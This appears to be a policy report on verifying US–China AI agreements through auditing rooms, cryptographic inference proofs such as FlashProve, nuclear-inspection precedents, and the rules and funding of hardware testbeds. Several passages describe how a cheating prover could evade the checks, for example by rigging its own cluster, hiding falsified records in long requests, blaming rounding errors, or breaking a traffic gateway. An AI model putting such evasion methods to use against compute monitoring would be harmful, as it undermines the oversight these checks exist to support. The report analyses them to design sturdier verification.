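A check can fail because the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the screening software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cheating becomes safer if the verifier accepts every excuse, but the agreement won't last long if it treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

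The rate at which honest checks fail limits how little cheating the verifier can detect. If one honest check in 100,000 fails and the room does 3,000 checks a day, an honest prover would have about 11 failures a year. A prover that falsified 0.1% of its records would add about three failures a day, too many to put down to chance. One that falsified a record in every million would add about one a year, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from the honest failures. Nobody knows the honest rate yet, and measuring it would take a working room and a long period of ordinary traffic.

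The rule that all three clusters must agree creates another difficulty. A guilty prover could program its own cluster to approve everything. The damning verdict would then not be released, and the verifier would learn only that the clusters had disagreed. A hostile verifier could cause disagreements to justify a wider search. The third cluster would show investigators which cluster disagreed with the other two, but that would settle the dispute only if both sides thought the third party was neutral. Cankaya wants any investigation to end by identifying either a fault or malice, but leaves the details to negotiators.

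### What nuclear inspectors tried

Verification has limited what nuclear treaties could cover. In 1963, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks points out were the kind that required intrusive verification.

A second treaty, in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it for years because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. Soviet scientists brought instruments to Nevada in August, and American scientists went to the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in September. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) reproduces a photograph of the two countries' flags side by side on the Nevada test tower.

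The American method used a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and the speed at which it shortened showed how large the explosion was. Both sides could compare the results with readings from the Soviet Union's preferred method, seismic measurement. They signed new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

An inspector who examines a nuclear warhead might learn how to build one. The CIVET and TRIS systems address this in much the same way as the auditing room. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. The software analyses the warhead's radiation and gives the inspectors only a yes or no. TRIS uses custom hardware that only compares a simplified radiation spectrum with a stored reference. The inspectors then have to be sure that the reference is genuine, as with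 Kimpson's reference recordings.

Both systems show that a machine can examine a secret and reveal very little about it. Neither is known to have verified warheads under a treaty in force, so there is no record of rival governments handling a disputed result.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Joint Verification Experiment tested a way to check a number that negotiators had fixed 14 years earlier. Negotiators working on AI don't have such a number. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, an auditing room could test the claim that an answer came from a model on the list, but it couldn't test the claim that a model is safe, however good the room's computers are.

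Shih and colleagues note that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need further research and testing. In 1988, by contrast, the American team brought a method it had already used on its own explosions. TRIS performs one fixed operation, but an auditing room would have to run large models and change its software as the rules changed. Both sides have found even simple electronics hard to trust, and a programmable AI cluster will be much harder.

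Another difference is that the two governments owned the weapons and the test sites, while private companies own most AI data centres. A government that agreed to host a room would be promising space in a building it did not own. Shih and colleagues therefore want industry practitioners involved as well as public authorities.

Panda, who wrote the piece with James McKeon, objects that people in AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Arms control verification checks whether rival states are keeping an agreement, by methods ranging from intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. An auditing room would have features of both, since it would serve a treaty between rivals but operate daily inside commercial buildings.

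The IAEA's methods also depend on a central body with the authority to apply them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI. One was the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of a data centre's hardware. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand one. Auditing rooms would also need such a list.

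According to Panda, the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and the same will probably be true of AI. Panda still recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. A small version of the 1988 experiment might be a reasonable start. Each country could host the other's equipment on a single rack that ran an openly published model on invented questions. There would be no secrets to leak, and both sides would learn how often honest checks fail.

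### Cryptographic proofs instead of rooms

The verifier could instead ask for a cryptographic proof like those FlashProve produces. It would check the proof at home on its own computers, so none of its machines would handle the prover's data. Nobody would have to power or guard a room, and flaws in the other side's chips would be much less of a concern. Cankaya treats this as a backup plan that would replace the rooms if proofs become practical.

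FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good measure of how close they are. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the model's weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
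| Prove answers | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Send the proof of a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Total GPU time, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

An earlier system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 2.6 tokens a second. FlashProve is more than 40 times as fast on a model that does slightly more work per token, although some of the gain comes from the newer GPU.

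Proving every answer would still be far too expensive, since a company would need at least 72 extra GPUs for each one that served customers. It could instead prove a random sample of about 3,000 requests, which would be enough to catch large-scale cheating. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in less than eight hours. The proofs would take up about 56 gigabytes, and the verifier could check them in about 45 minutes by running 24 checks in parallel, one per thread, if the threads didn't slow each other down.

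FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens in one request, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The average prompt on OpenRouter is more than five times that long. If the verifier could sample only short requests, a prover could hide its cheating in long ones.

FlashProve is also designed for a different verifier. It hides the weights, but it assumes the verifier is the user, who already has the question and the answer. A rival state should see neither, so the proof would have to refer to the hashes from the network tap and show that the answer broke no rules. Cankaya adds that proof systems generally require the prover to publish the model's architecture, which a frontier developer may consider a trade secret. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof, so the prover could still blame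 a mismatch on rounding errors.

The verifier would have to trust the checking program, but could at least read its code. FlashProve comes with a fast checker for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. A suspicious government could write its own checker from the published specification, which is a much smaller job than building a trustworthy GPU.

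Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But FlashProve covers only inference, and Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference alone. An auditing room could also rerun steps of a training run, because it can run any program both sides accept. FlashProve could already take over many of the short inference checks, so fewer secrets would pass through the room.

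## Who gets access, who controls the tests and who publishes

Nobody has built a shared auditing room yet, so working rules for access have to come from places that already admit researchers or plan to test equipment. The table compares eight of these places.

| Operator | Hardware | Access | Who gets in | Who controls the tests | Duty to publish | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 80 A100s | Computing time | Machine learning safety researchers | The user | Not stated | 109 papers by the end of 2024 |
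| NAIRR, a US government programme | Supercomputers, company services, some testbeds | Mostly computing time | Teams at eligible US organisations | The user | Results must be open | Pilot served about 900 teams and educators |
| CloudLab, mainly at three US universities | Over 1,000 servers, few with recent GPUs | Bare metal | Projects led by a senior researcher | The user | Not stated | Hundreds of papers |
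| ExCL, at Oak Ridge | H100s, A100s, MI300As, FPGAs | Bare metal on some machines | Researchers who show need and competence | The user, under rules that bar most attacks | Not stated | None known on verification |
| Argonne AI Testbed | AI chips from companies other than NVIDIA | Computing time | Approved proposals | The user | Not stated | None known on verification |
| Lucid, in Sunnyvale | One cabinet, no guaranteed GPUs | Physical | "Qualified" researchers | The visitor, under a plan Lucid accepts | A paper, report or blog post | None public |
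| European institute, with Lucid | 16 H100s | In-path devices on live jobs | Lucid and the red team; no open call | The institute | All results, including negative ones | None public |
| Amodo | H200s | Sensors on a GPU; taps in a pilot | Not stated | Amodo or the visiting researcher | Not stated | Two power-monitoring studies, memory-wipe tests |

Amodo is the only operator here with a clear link to published verification experiments, and it doesn't seem to have a public rule for deciding who gets access. Informal access may be enough while a few researchers who know each other share a few GPUs, but it would be harder to defend once strangers started competing for places.

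### Open admission or vetting

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that number optimistic. The engineers the field needs mostly work on other things and have no publications in AI safety. A host that selected applicants by track record would turn many of them away, along with the independent researchers whom Lucid invites to Sunnyvale.

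However, a visitor who can open the hardware can also leave behind changes, such as altered firmware, that affect the next user. Hosts also have few ways to tell whether a visiting engineer is just curious or wants to study another customer's cabling.

A different worry, that open programmes would teach people how to cheat, seems weaker. Under a real agreement, the prover would have the verification equipment in its own building and so would know the system in detail. A check that works only while its design stays secret would therefore be of little use against a state.

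It would make sense to vet applicants according to what they could damage. ExCL already requires more skill from users who want more control. A host could also consider what will happen to the machine after the experiment. Someone who wants to attack an isolated server that the host is about to scrap needs little vetting, but someone who wants to put a prototype in the path of customers' jobs needs a lot. Hosts should also publish their criteria and the number of applicants they reject, because a host that requires applicants to be "qualified" without explaining the term could use it to refuse a critic.

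### A vendor as host

The Sunnyvale cage exists because a company that sells verification products paid for it. A vendor understands the equipment, can repair it quickly and has a reason to keep the programme going. An independent laboratory might take years to find the money and staff.

However, a vendor that chooses which applicants to admit has a conflict of interest. It may be reluctant to admit someone who wants to break its flagship product or test a competitor's. It could keep such applicants out without suppressing any results, by preferring projects that are likely to go well.

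In its European project, Lucid Computing gives the institute control of the attacks, and describes this separation, more than any particular component, as one of its key contributions. An independent host also has interests. The institute has to keep its users' jobs running, and its government might be embarrassed if the equipment failed or the red team missed something obvious.

Independent reviewers are also scarce in such a small field. Lucid cites Amodo's progress report to show why its own testbed is needed, and Amodo promotes Lucid's testbed alongside its own pilot. Neither practice is improper, but a reviewer from one company is not a disinterested judge of the other. Red-team members should disclose who has paid them over the past few years, and for what.

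IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies help to attack a future verifiable data centre. They would probably be better at it than any academic team. But an agency that found a way to cheat undetected might keep it secret, either to use against a rival or to avoid revealing its methods. Everyone else would then see a misleadingly good test result, even if the agency was independent of the vendor.

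### Publishing everything, or waiting for a repair

Suppose an inspector's true detection rate for hidden bypasses is 80%, and twenty teams each run a trial with ten bypasses. The chance of a perfect score is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so about two teams will get one. If only those two publish, readers will see 20 detections out of 20 and wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 86%, even though both reports are accurate. A duty to publish negative results prevents this, provided the host also registers each trial before it begins.

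Flaws in commercial chips are a harder case. The H100s in a testbed are the same product that hospitals and banks use, and publishing a detailed account of an attack before the manufacturer had a fix would put those customers at risk. This is why NVIDIA requested embargoes for the two memory attacks described earlier.

Delaying publication can also cause harm, for example if a government is about to rely on a check that a red team has already beaten. Some flaws can't be repaired in existing hardware, so waiting for a fix could mean waiting until everyone has replaced their servers. Manufacturers may also dismiss physical attacks as outside their responsibility, as Intel and AMD appeared to do with Battering RAM, in which case no fix will come.

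Publishing in two stages would answer most of these objections. The red team would promptly announce that a claim had failed and state the level of access, time and money the attack took, but hold back the technique until a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, already does something similar. It normally gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw, and in 2025 it began a trial of announcing within about a week that it had reported one, without technical details. Even a bare announcement gives attackers a hint about where to look, but the hint would do less harm now than later because no treaty depends on this equipment yet.

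### Live jobs and other people's data

Live jobs are the best measure of false alarms, but the users who submitted them didn't necessarily agree to take part in an experiment.

How much users are exposed depends on what the equipment records. Lucid's network devices don't copy the traffic, but designs that give the verifier only signed hashes, such as the one in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, require the operator to keep the original data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation counts storing personal data as processing it, so an archive of people's prompts would need a legal basis even if nobody read it.

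Using only the jobs of people who consent would solve this, but testing would take longer. Lucid's 16 GPUs would take just over six months of continuous work to reach the 72,000 GPU-hours calculated earlier for testing a monitor's false-alarm rate. If only a quarter of the jobs came from users who had agreed, it would take about two years, longer than the whole project. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, because a company with a secretive new training method is probably the least likely to volunteer, and its jobs might look strangest to a monitor.

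Hosts could start with invented prompts and their own staff's jobs, and move to customers' jobs only after the device has run for some weeks without dropping connections. A device that handles decrypted questions and answers should go through all of these steps, but one that takes only coarse power readings could reasonably skip some.

### Foreign researchers

An American host that lets a foreign engineer open a server may have to consider export law, even if nothing leaves the building. Section 734.13 of the US Export Administration Regulations treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. "Technology" here means technical information, such as how to design or manufacture a controlled item. Section 734.15 counts a visual inspection as a release if it reveals such information, though looking at the outside of a circuit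 board may not reveal any. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. For others, whether the host needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

Section 734.8 exempts technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A duty to publish, like the one in Sunnyvale, could therefore make it easier to admit foreigners. If the researchers accept a restriction on publication, the exemption may not apply until the restriction ends, so a long embargo on disclosing a flaw could create a legal problem for a team with foreign members. The exemption also doesn't cover confidential information that a chip manufacturer gives the team in advance.

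Security rules add further limits. ExCL, for example, restricts foreign nationals to remote access, which is understandable at a US Department of Energy laboratory. The chips are subject to export controls, and a red team learns how to defeat their protections.

Neither China nor the United States will trust a check that only the other has tested. Chinese and Western researchers have written about verification together (Shih and colleagues), but joint work on hardware needs a more careful arrangement. The first joint trials could take place in a third country, on older chips and openly published models, though that country's export rules would also apply. Alternatively, a foreign team could send its sensor with full design files, have local technicians install it, and watch by video. This would test the sensor but not whether the team's inspectors could find a hidden cable, which is one of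 the main reasons to send them.

### Who should choose the claims?

Lucid chose the three claims for its European testbed. It was already developing location checks and power measurement, so its choice probably reflects what it could build as well as what a treaty would need. Amodo asks governments and AI developers for guidance in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Some of its tools would serve several claims, but others would serve only one, and years of work on those could be wasted if negotiators wanted something else.

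AI companies know which claims they could accept, but a company that has to prove a claim will tend to choose a test it can pass. Governments know which agreements they might sign, but they may ask for something that no instrument can measure. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would ask companies and governments which agreements might be useful, then turn their answers into mock agreements for teams to try to break.

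One claim that isn't on Lucid's list comes from *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow down as soon as possible. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on these verified reports, including limits that don't mention computing, because a company could break the rules on machines that nobody was effectively monitoring.

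None of the testbeds in the table looks ready to test such a report. A power meter can't distinguish safety research from other research, since both involve training and running models. Auditors would have to read code, look at schedules and talk to staff. Hardware could still help check whether the reported total matches what the machines did.

The red team should help define what would make the claim false, no matter who picks it. For example, "This cluster ran only inference" leaves open whether a small update to a model counts as training, and whether the cluster may generate answers that another cluster will train on. If the parties settle these cases after an attack has succeeded, the builder has a strong incentive to decide that the attack didn't count.

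A technical design can also make the choice less important. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so the same recorded hashes could later support several claims. However, the host has to store more data than any one claim would require.

### Inference first?

The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for an international slowdown, released on 9 July 2026 (Larsen, 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*). According to Lui, it proposes focusing first on inference-only verification and then on verified training.

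There is a good technical case for that order. During inference the model's weights stay fixed, so a verifier with a copy can rerun any answer from the question and a few settings, whereas each step of training depends on every earlier one. The most advanced methods, including exact replay and FlashProve, were designed for or tested on inference. Inference also brings in the companies' revenue, so an agreement that allowed it to continue would cost them less than one that switched everything off.

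However, inference checks aren't ready. The thresholds given earlier for accounting for computation, wiping memory and limiting covert channels come from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which treats meeting any one of them as enough to slow training substantially. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

Lui warns against relying mostly on inference-only verification, but doesn't argue that it is useless or that everyone should switch to verifying training. Inference checks suit a complete pause on training, while training checks could let some training continue.

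The people asking for verification tools mostly don't seem to want a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July, but wrote on 30 November that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If researchers built only inference checks, they might end up with good tools for a pause that the leading companies oppose. IFP also argues that without technology for more targeted agreements, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

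Verifiers may also need to check inference. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A company could break this rule through inference alone, by having the model write research code. Recomputation can show which model ran, but it is much harder to establish what the model was used for, and the verifier would need to know both.

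Data centres that ran only inference would still contain the chips. Larsen relays Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would leave a lot of "dry tinder", meaning computers that a country could quickly turn back to AI research if the agreement collapsed. Verification might give some warning of this but wouldn't remove the risk. Larsen also guesses that cutting research computing to a tenth would slow an AI-driven acceleration only about sixfold, so a check that missed a tenth of the computing could still let a hidden project make useful progress.

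Building equipment for inference first still seems right, because training checks would need many of the same taps, seals and trusted machines, but it would be a mistake to leave training until inference was finished. A host with one eight-GPU server could run a modest training experiment now. Training a model with 8 billion parameters typically requires storing about 14 bytes of state per parameter, or 112 gigabytes. If the prover saved this state every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run, the copies would take up about 11 terabytes. The verifier could pick one interval at random, rerun it with deterministic software and compare the end state with the saved copy. Each check would repeat 1% of the run, and the experiment would measure how often an honest run fails to match.

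### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The Pacing the Frontier statement appeared on 28 July 2026. WDEZ reports that the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies developing frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). IFP later counted over 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

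The signatories were worried about AI systems taking over the work of developing their successors. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause.

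Critics have mostly objected to how little it specifies. Nolan calls its language careful and slightly vague. IFP complains that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims about automation and its risks, and that their request could cover many different policies, some of which might hold back useful technology. IFP still thinks preparation is worthwhile and offers 23 recommendations.

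Others disagree about who should act first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. Hardware would then be less urgent because, as IFP notes, a government may be able to enforce domestic rules by threatening legal action. A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asks the companies to act before governments do, by negotiating a pacing framework that third parties can verify. Those third parties would need some kind of access, which the companies would have to grant voluntarily.

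It's unclear what public funding has followed the statement. IFP later found that no organisation had a mandate to ensure verification technology could be deployed if governments needed it soon. The National Science Foundation's new NAIRR operations centre continues an older programme and mostly provides computing time. Lucid's European host has government funding, but neither its country nor the amount is public, so this funding can't be counted as an EU response. It's also unclear whether Britain or the EU has started its own programme since July.

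### Who should pay?

According to IFP, one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Lucid's $13 million investment round might not cover such a cluster. Hardware also goes out of date, and the experiments that most need physical access to it are the most likely to destroy it.

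AI companies are the obvious donors of hardware, because they own the machines and say they want to be able to verify each other. IFP suggests that they and the large cloud providers donate hardware to testbeds where researchers could tamper with components and even break them. Donors might give only their oldest chips, or expect a say in what researchers do with them. NAIRR already has to let applicants hide some proposals from the companies that contribute to it.

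Governments have a better claim to represent the public, and IFP thinks most verification technology is too far from a commercial product for industry to develop alone. It wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, whose work goes well beyond verification, and new research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. But a defence agency might classify the results, which would prevent them from being used to reassure a foreign government.

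Philanthropists can move faster, and IFP proposes that they fund prizes. A simple prize suits a problem with a clear goal, such as making a cryptographic proof require less computation, but it pays nothing to someone who spends a year showing that a popular method doesn't work. IFP's larger competition avoids this by also rewarding teams that break a mock agreement without being caught, or prove that another team has broken one. Each team would get full access to a cluster of less than a megawatt. At 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, a megawatt would run at most about 950 GPUs, before allowing for cooling. That is about sixty times as many as Lucid has in Europe.

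Splitting the costs would reduce each donor's influence. Companies could supply the machines, while public or charitable funders could pay for the red team and for publishing the results. Those companies should have no say in the test plan.

### A minimum agreement for one in-path trial

The terms below are based on the cases, but no host has adopted them. They assume a 90-day trial of a traffic-recording gateway, like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, on one server with eight GPUs. The numbers are suggestions.

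| Issue | Proposed term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The host lists permitted attacks in writing, including which parts the red team may ruin | ExCL's rules prohibit most attacks |
| Test plan | Someone independent of the builder writes it and files a dated copy before the trial | The European testbed |
| Liability | A reserve from the funder covers the server's replacement value; the researcher pays only for breaking the agreed rules | No published precedent among the cases |
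| Downtime | Up to 24 hours in agreed windows; the host may remove the device at any time | Estimate of 16 hours for a gateway trial |
| Data handling | Invented prompts for 30 days, then jobs from users who consent; only hashes and measurements leave the site; the host deletes archived traffic 30 days after the trial | Lucid's limits on copying; the gateway's need for an archive |
| Disclosure | The parties announce a failed claim within 7 days; the technique follows after 90 days, or 120 if a repair is nearly ready | NVIDIA's embargoes; Project Zero |
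| Publication | The researcher may publish any result; the host has 14 days to mark confidential details but can't block the findings | Sunnyvale and the European testbed |

Liability is likely to cause the most argument, because the host might blame the gateway for a GPU failure that would have happened anyway. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate estimated earlier from one of Meta's training runs, a server with eight GPUs has about a 29% chance of at least one failure in 90 days. The parties could agree that the reserve pays for any failure during installation or an attack, or in the following 24 hours, and that the host pays for the rest unless an engineer acceptable to both sides traces the fault to the gateway.

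They also need to decide what the gateway does when it breaks. It can let traffic through, which keeps customers' jobs running but allows data to leave unrecorded, or it can block traffic, which keeps the record complete but stops the jobs. A treaty verifier would want it to block traffic, because otherwise a prover could break the gateway on purpose. For a first trial, most hosts would probably accept only a gateway that lets traffic through. In that case, the write-up should count every unrecorded minute as a gateway failure, and a host shouldn't be able to remove that figure by calling it confidential.
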